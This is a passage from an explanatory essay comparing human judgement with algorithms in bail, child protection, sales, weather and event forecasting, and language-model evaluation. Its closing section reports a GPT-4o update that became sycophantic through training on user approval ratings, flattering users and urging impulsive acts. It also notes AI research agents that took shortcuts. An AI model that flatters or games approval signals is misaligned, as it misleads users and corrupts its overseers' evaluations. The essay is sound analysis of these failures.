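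The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result appears to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Most defendants commit no new offence, so if needless bail counts as heavily as a missed offence, a harsher rule can easily make more errors even when it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County judge may also have had better private information, because lawyers at the live hearing sometimes described the defendant's job, family and local ties.

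The Dane County results are provisional. The researchers' *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* states that the data cover half of the cases and half of the follow-up period, and are meant to illustrate methods, not to support substantive conclusions.

In a similar trial in Utah, judges were harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 53% of all cases decided without the score, judges imposed cash bail when the recommendation was release. With the score, this fell to 46%. The judges' harshness was not entirely arbitrary. Without the score, 14.0% of the defendants who got bail despite a recommendation to release had a new arrest within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom the judge also released. But a yes-or-no recommendation hides differences between defendants' records, and bail may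 affect later behaviour, so this gap cannot show how much useful information the judges had that the score lacked.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a court where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences a decision has for the judge. A judge who follows a recommendation can presumably defend the decision more easily if the defendant reoffends.

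### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a screener at the child-protection agency reads the report, checks the family's records and decides whether to send an investigator. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners also see a risk score that a model calculates from county data.

For a time, a software fault gave the screeners wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

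The screeners could have done this without suspecting a software error, because someone who judges each case partly on its own facts will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the errors by recalculating the scores, not by following up the children. Their result is good evidence that screeners can protect families from a malfunctioning model, but it does not show that screeners can improve on one that works.

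*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence of such an improvement. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, workers had access to an algorithm's score for only some of their decisions about whom to investigate. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency has investigated their families, so this outcome largely avoids the selective-labels problem.

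In early results from the trial, workers with the tool investigated fewer of the families it rated as high-risk than workers without it, and more of the families it rated as low-risk. Grimon and Mills found that workers looked more closely at complementary information when they had the score. Perhaps the score saved them from working out the risk in a family's history, which left more time for the details of the new allegation. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. But children had fewer injuries even though workers with the tool departed from its ranking, so automatic decisions might well have lost some of the benefit.

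A second trial produced gains in a more predictable way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and were placed in foster care more often, while little changed for the rest. Later maltreatment reports fell. Together, the trials suggest that a score can help in more than one way, and that how often workers follow it is a poor measure of its value.

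In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used recordings of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores, ignored middling ones and explained away scores that conflicted with their own view. Explaining away a score is reasonable when the score leaves something out, but the same habit would let caseworkers keep a mistaken opinion. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screeners, found that those who had done the job before the tool arrived departed from its scores more often than newer colleagues and sent more reports for investigation. It is unclear which group was right more often.

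### Racial disparities

Overrides can also change how an agency treats different groups. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, examined four years of decisions in Allegheny County. If the agency had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was nine points.

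Interviews with the screeners suggest one reason. A model built from county records counts a parent's past contact with courts and public services, which may be more common among Black families. GroupLens (2022), in a summary of the research, describes a case in which a worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

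A smaller gap may or may not be an improvement. If the screeners ignored old convictions that do predict harm, they made decisions more equal by leaving some children at greater risk. But the convictions may mostly have reflected heavier policing, in which case the screeners corrected an error in the score. We can't tell from the disparity figures which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

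### Aims that the score leaves out

Even if overrides make predictions less accurate, they may not be mistakes. A judge might jail a man with a 10% risk of rearrest because he has threatened to kill his wife, and release a shoplifter with a 30% risk. A study that counts every new arrest equally would record this as poor judgement. A screener might also close a high-scoring case because a grandmother has moved in to look after the children. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that discretion is especially valuable when the data leave out morally relevant facts.

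*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of Virginia judges who at first changed their sentences in response to a risk score but came to rely on it less. They still considered factors other than the risk of reoffending, including the defendant's age. One drawback of using the score was that young defendants received longer sentences relative to others. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may reasonably see youth as grounds for mercy.

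Researchers can test part of this objection by scoring the same decisions on several outcomes. A judge who tolerates missed court dates to prevent violence should look skilled when only violent offences are counted. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new offences and violent offences, and the results were similar each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model could reduce racial disparities and every category of crime, including violent crime, at the same time.

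Angelova and colleagues also tested fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of the judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the low-skill judges were not, in general, giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

This reply is convincing for bail in that city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who overrode the score to serve other aims was also going beyond the law. The reply is weaker where the law allows other aims. Imai, Jiang and colleagues note that New York directs judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, while Arizona and Iowa have them weigh other factors too. Sentencing has several legitimate aims, and a child-protection agency has to consider the harm an investigation does to a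 family as well as the harm it might prevent.

Scoring on several outcomes also works only for outcomes that someone has recorded and assigned a cost. Angelova and colleagues based their cost estimates on the least costly offence in each category, so crimes against people were counted as assault rather than murder. A judge who jails many harmless defendants to avoid one killing would get little credit under this measure. Such a judge may still be wrong, since murders by released defendants are rare and hard to predict, but this measure does not show whether that is the case.

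Risk scores also leave out whether the intervention would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues distinguish defendants who will stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, those who will offend regardless, and those whom bail would push into crime. A risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released without bail, so it does not show whether bail would prevent a crime, cause one or make no difference. When they varied the weight they gave to the harms of bail, crime and needless detention, their estimates of how well the Utah judges had done changed substantially. The judges looked much worse than a simple decision rule when bail itself counted as a serious harm. Anyone evaluating overrides therefore has to state what they count as harm before calling any override an error.

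### Slow and one-sided feedback

Judges and screeners don't get the quick, clear feedback that skilled intuition requires. A judge who jails someone needlessly never finds out, and one who releases someone may learn of a new offence months later, or not at all if a colleague hears the next case. A screener who closes a case may hear of the family again only if someone makes another report, and the agency may never learn of a child's injuries. So it is not surprising that the more experienced bail judges were no better than the others at overriding the algorithm.

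The feedback judges get is mostly about one kind of mistake. A violent crime by a released defendant can make the news, while a needless month in jail seldom does. Low-skill judges become harsher after such crimes, as one would expect of people who learn mainly from conspicuous failures. Public scrutiny does not correct this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

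## Forecasters of sales, weather and world events

Unlike judges, people who forecast sales, weather and world events nearly always learn the outcome, whatever they predicted, so researchers can score their forecasts. If good feedback were enough for people to improve on a model, these forecasters should be able to do it.

### Adjusting a sales forecast

In many companies, software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the figure. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies that worked this way. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

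Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy the most, while small ones often reduced it. A planner who changes a forecast by a third probably has a reason, such as a promotion that isn't in the software's data, but one who changes it by 2% may only be reacting to random variation in recent sales.

Cuts to the software's forecasts were also much more likely to help than increases. Increases were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attributed to optimism. Even an increase in the right direction can be large enough to make the forecast worse. If the software predicts 1,000 units and the planner raises this to 1,200, the change helps only if demand exceeds 1,100.

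The planners remained optimistic although they regularly saw sales figures. Those figures show how wrong the final forecast was, but planners can check whether the software's original forecast would have been closer only if someone has kept both forecasts. Sales can also understate demand, because when a shop orders too little and sells out, its sales records don't include what else customers would have bought.

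### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with a model's instead of letting managers adjust the model. The managers predicted things such as catalogue clothing sales and the share of coupons that shoppers would redeem. A simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

Blattberg and Hoch explain this by saying that models and managers make errors for different reasons. A model weighs its data the same way every time, unaffected by boredom or office politics, but it uses only the variables someone gave it. A manager may notice that a style is going out of fashion, but weighs the facts inconsistently. Errors with different causes often fall in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out when the two forecasts are averaged. If a dress sells 1,000 units, and the model predicted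 900 and the manager 1,150, the average is wrong by only 25.

The manager doesn't have to be as good as the model for this to work. Suppose neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. Let k be the manager's typical error divided by the model's, and r the correlation between their errors. Then:

average's mean squared error = model's mean squared error × (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4

The average of the manager's and the model's forecasts is more accurate than the model alone whenever k² + 2rk is less than 3, where k is the manager's typical error divided by the model's and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the manager's typical error can be up to 1.7 times the model's. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3.

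An average limits the damage a mistaken manager can do, but many retailers let their merchants override the tool entirely. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this policy with a car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. Overrides reduced profitability by almost 6%, but they increased it for products whose sales were still growing. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on these products, so the merchants' knowledge of the market was more useful. Overrides did harm when products were established and the tool had a long sales record to learn from.

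### Weather forecasters and their computers

Weather forecasters have started from computer guidance for decades, and their advantage depends heavily on which guidance they are compared with. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) examined two decades of American rain forecasts. The forecasters beat two American models by 20–40% at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, but beat the stronger European model by only 5–15%. They did not beat the best statistically corrected combination of many model runs.

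Baars and Mass had reported something similar in 2005. By most measures, an average of three statistically corrected forecasts matched or beat the US National Weather Service's forecasters. The forecasters did best when temperatures were far from normal and on the first day, when they can use observations that arrived after the computer began its run. Novak and colleagues also found large improvements when forecasters changed the predicted temperature by at least 8°F (4.4°C), much as Fildes and colleagues found for large adjustments to sales forecasts.

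### The 2025 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and strongest winds every six hours, up to five days ahead. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in their daily work for the first time. The best model, from Google DeepMind, learns patterns from past weather and storms instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. The forecasters could consult its predictions before issuing their own, so the accuracy of the official forecast measures how well overseers did with the AI's help.

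*Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on the same sets of forecasts. The first table gives the average error in a storm's position, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
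| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead there as slight. In the Pacific, its four-day error was 27% smaller. The five-day figures are less certain because they come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

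The forecasters did better on intensity. This table gives the average error in maximum wind speed, in knots.

| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
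| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The forecasters would have predicted storms' paths better by copying the AI. Like Agarwal's radiologists, they gave it too little weight, but they had a better excuse. The model was new and missed the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, so nobody knew how good it was. The center usually blends several models, which had worked well. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season* that the center's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every time range in 2024.

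Blending works less well when one model is much more accurate than the rest. In five-day forecasts for the Atlantic, the main American physics-based model had an average error of 362 nautical miles, 2.1 times DeepMind's. By Blattberg and Hoch's logic, an equally weighted average of the two forecasts would probably have been less accurate than DeepMind's alone, even if their errors were unrelated.

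Even before AI, the forecasters had added little to the best model averages. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the leading averages. The forecasters had more of an advantage in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. NOAA, which runs the center, reports that five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, forecasters predicted it would rapidly become a category 4 hurricane.

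Cangialosi and colleagues measured this advantage by dividing the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of times it was forecast, occurred or both. Official forecasts scored higher than the models available at the time. But the comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. Two of its three seasons also came before the center began using AI models.

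### The 2026 season, and a steadier forecast

Preliminary figures for 2026 show a larger gap on storm tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, while its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) found it still ahead on tracks in mid-October. The Atlantic evidence is limited because there were only ten named storms there, one of which became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

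That hurricane, Isaias, fits the pattern of 2025. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's did.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the company's model can give an extra day of warning. Compared with the official forecasts of 2025, the gain was close to a day only in the Pacific, where the model's four-day track error was about the same as the forecasters' three-day error. In the Atlantic, the model's three-day forecasts were slightly less accurate than the official 60-hour forecasts, so the gain was less than half a day.

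Success at predicting storm tracks also doesn't carry over to other tasks. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple projection from past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. Before then, a forecaster who trusted the model's wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have made the same mistake as someone who relies on a good auditor to spot fraud.

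Human forecasters also provide steadier forecasts, a benefit that the error tables don't measure. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, but the center prefers to shift its forecast gradually because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller track errors overall but jumped about, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

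The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A forecaster who already expects to move the track further east tomorrow is not publishing their best estimate today. This counts as an error when forecasts are scored for accuracy, although a county planning an evacuation may be better off with the steadier forecast. Software could also smooth the track, so keeping forecasts steady does not by itself require a human forecaster.

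### Professional forecasters against bots

Nothing like a physics model exists for questions about world events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Until recently, people were clearly the best at answering them. The forecasting website Metaculus has tested this since 2024 by running tournaments for bots that use language models to research a question and give a probability. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, forecasters picked by the company, called Pros, answer some of the same questions.

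Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the better team gave that outcome a probability about 22% higher, such as 61% instead of 50%.

| Season | Pros' lead over the bots, in points per question |
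|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to 50.1% instead of 50%. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The teams may be equally good, but either could have a modest advantage that would take more questions to detect.

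The best individual people still beat the best individual bots. When Wilson ranked each person and bot separately, pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time one had won. The Cup adds up points across questions and over time, so it also rewards forecasters for keeping every prediction up to date, which is easier for software than for a person with a job. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster but also works with an AI forecasting company.

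The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on another benchmark, this time with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market's price. Part of the systems' accuracy on those questions therefore comes from human traders, just as some of the CONCERN score's accuracy comes from nurses.

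### What a tie leaves unsettled

Two teams with the same score may still have different information. Suppose the Pros give one event an 80% chance and another 60%, the bots give them 60% and 80%, and both events happen. The teams tie, but averaging their forecasts gives 70% for each event, which scores about one point per question better than either team. That gain is four times the gap between the teams in the summer.

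Under this scoring rule, the average of two teams' forecasts always does at least as well as the mean of their separate scores. Two tied teams therefore never score worse by averaging, and they score better whenever they disagree. The gain is larger when their errors differ more. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors on real questions were positively correlated, which reduces the gain.

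Another good bot might offer the same benefit for much less money. The bots' team already combines ten bots, so the Pros are worth adding only if they improve it more than an eleventh bot would. Adding more bots does not always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the Pros. To find out which addition helps more, someone would have to score forecasts on the same questions from the ten-bot team, that team plus another bot, and that team plus the Pros.

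Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article in The Economist, raises the possibility of a limit on forecasting accuracy that neither people nor AI can pass. If the human and AI teams had both reached it, their probabilities would be nearly identical and averaging them would gain nothing. Large disagreements between equally accurate teams would show that combining their forecasts could still add information.

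Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters together with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic of averaging supports it as long as superforecasters and AI make different mistakes. The improvement may not be worth it, since a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

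### Facts the model has not received

People's forecasts added most where they had facts that the model lacked. The sales planner knew about a promotion, the merchant knew a new product's market, and the weather forecaster had seen the latest observations. This advantage lasts only until someone gives the model those facts. A planner no longer has to allow for promotions once the software receives the company's promotion calendar, and a bot that can search the news has most of the information a Pro has. Metaculus asks about public events, on which a Pro rarely has private information, so we can infer little from the tie there about a manager who knows that a major customer is about to leave.

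The hurricane forecasters had more information than the model but predicted storm tracks less accurately, just as many of the clinicians had more information than the formulas that outperformed them. The model did better mainly because it learned more from past weather, not because it was given information that only the forecasters had.

Even without extra facts, people may have an advantage in knowing which information to ignore. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts in response to prominent news, and were right. It argues that an AI tied to market prices cannot show this restraint, because its forecasts move with the market. This is one example chosen by an interested party, and developers could teach a model to discount market swings.

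Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory in an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Overseers often face such questions because they need to know what will happen if they act. Even professional forecasters get poor feedback on these questions, because only one party wins and nobody sees what the market would have done if the other had.

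## Human testers and reviewers of language models

Companies that develop language models also have to weigh people's impressions against measurements. Before a release, they run automated tests and ask experienced staff to try the model. In April 2025, staff impressions at OpenAI conflicted with the measurements, and the company followed the measurements, a decision it later regretted.

### The update that flattered its users

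On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had checked it. Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with it. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced model designers also talked to the model to see how it behaved, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

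The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

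The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

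None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test had a less obvious weakness. It relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had just trained the model to score well on. A model that earns approval by flattering people will do well in both training and the test, so the test result adds little to the training result. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written guidelines for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so their opinion was a more independent piece of evidence.

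OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches if qualitative signals were poor, even when A/B tests looked good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was following automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the vibe checks.

### How often is an uneasy tester right?

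This lesson is based on one case. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They may have noticed the flattery without recognising it, or disliked something harmless and been right by luck that the model had a problem.

Meehl would have asked how often testers are right when they say a model feels off. Nobody has published that figure, or how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, gives reasons to expect many false alarms. He writes that odd-feeling models are common in development, that it is hard to identify what is wrong with them, and that testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

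Suppose a company tests 50 updates, two of which have a serious fault, and its testers feel uneasy about both. If they also feel uneasy about three of the 48 good updates, 40% of their warnings are right. If they feel uneasy about 24 of the good ones, fewer than 8% are right. In either case, the company could tell the same story about a warning it should have heeded. But blocking every update that worries the testers would delay 1.5 good updates for each bad one in the first case and 12 in the second. With the less reliable testers, blocking them all makes sense only if releasing a bad update does more than 12 times as much harm as delaying a good one. Otherwise, the company would do better to treat unease as a reason to look for a fault. At OpenAI, a short set of conversations in which users described bad ideas might have been enough to find the fault.

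To learn which kind of testers it has, a company would need to collect their ratings of every update before they see any test results, and then record which updates needed repair. OpenAI's promise makes this harder, because if it blocks an update over a bad feeling, the public never uses that version and nobody learns whether the testers were right, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. OpenAI also plans an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch, and their reports could supply some of the missing outcomes.

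### Readers who recognise machine-written text

Researchers can count false alarms more easily when they know the right answers in advance. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or by language models. The human-written articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and the models wrote theirs under the same titles. Nine freelancers read the first 60 articles, half of them machine-written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

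| | Machine-written articles caught | Human-written articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five readers who often did | 93% | 4% | 4.4 |

A flag from an experienced reader had a likelihood ratio of about 23, compared with 1.1 for the other readers, who were almost as confident. Russell and colleagues found the first experienced reader in a mixed group of five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did about as well, so the first reader's success was probably not luck.

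The five experienced readers went on to judge 240 more articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had disguised by having a model paraphrase them or make them sound more human. The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which was machine-written. The better version of Pangram, a commercial detector, was wrong about five, missing one machine-written article and wrongly flagging four human-written ones as machine-written. That difference is too small to show that the readers were more accurate. But the two never erred on the same article, so someone using both would have needed to recheck only the six on which they disagreed.

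Of the 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written and disguised, two other detectors, GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, caught 47% and 7%. The five readers' vote caught all 30, though at the study's rates the readers cost about $14 per article.

Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One reader caught between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches, but later caught only five of the 30 undisguised articles by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, and the researchers never told readers which answers were wrong, so the reader had no reason to look for other cues.

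The readers probably first learned their skill from a kind of feedback. People who edit a chatbot's drafts for a living know where each draft came from, so they have studied many correctly labelled examples. But those examples teach them about the models they use. All the models in this study date from 2024, so its accuracy figures may not apply to text from current models.

Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' explanations into a guidebook, much as Militello had condensed the neonatal nurses' cues into rules. Given the guidebook and told to reason step by step, GPT-4o caught 78% of all the machine-written articles but only one of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles. Perhaps the readers used cues they had not managed to write down, or GPT-4o applied the written ones badly. A stronger model might do better with the same guidebook.

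### Authors who graded an AI agent's research

Research has no answer key, so evaluators often rely on expert opinion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate computing time for experiments.

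The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but neither paper made substantial progress on its question. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

The agents had also received reviews from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. However, it listed the most damaging criticisms among many minor ones, and it usually chose "weak reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human experts mainly added a sense of which faults were fatal.

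Two bad papers are a weak test of both human and AI reviewers. A reviewer who rejects everything would have got both right. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviews, but it also applies to the human ones. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A simple script that checked page length would have rejected both papers too, because each ran to ten pages and the limit was nine.

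Blind reviewers are hardly a better standard than the original authors, who had at least spent months on the question. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and other materials so that readers can judge, though one of the agents' papers has to stay private for now.

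Twelve collaborators predicted the outcome before seeing any results. Their predictions are a small record of how well people in the field can judge what agents will do.

| Prediction | Collaborators' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper earns at least a weak accept | 30% (median) | No |
| Original authors find something of interest | 60% (median) | Yes |
| Agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
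| Agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it cannot fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Agent cherry-picks its results | 7 of 11 expected it | No sign of it |
| Paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes |

The collaborators correctly predicted the agents' poor research judgement but were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Two papers are too few to measure the collaborators' accuracy. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But developers have since released stronger models, so the forecasts and grades describe the agents of mid-2026.

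### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge a model's effect on their own work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

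Those tools are now obsolete. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR considers the results too unreliable to show how much AI speeds people up.

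Developers may still have some sense of which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers made those predictions before learning whether they could use AI. If the difference is real, developers can misjudge the size of the benefit and still have a useful sense of which tasks to use AI for.

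The wording of the question also changes the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who reported working a median of three times as fast with AI but said it raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour has saved many hours of work, but might never have built the dashboard otherwise. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects these employees had learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, though they may have overcorrected or do different work.

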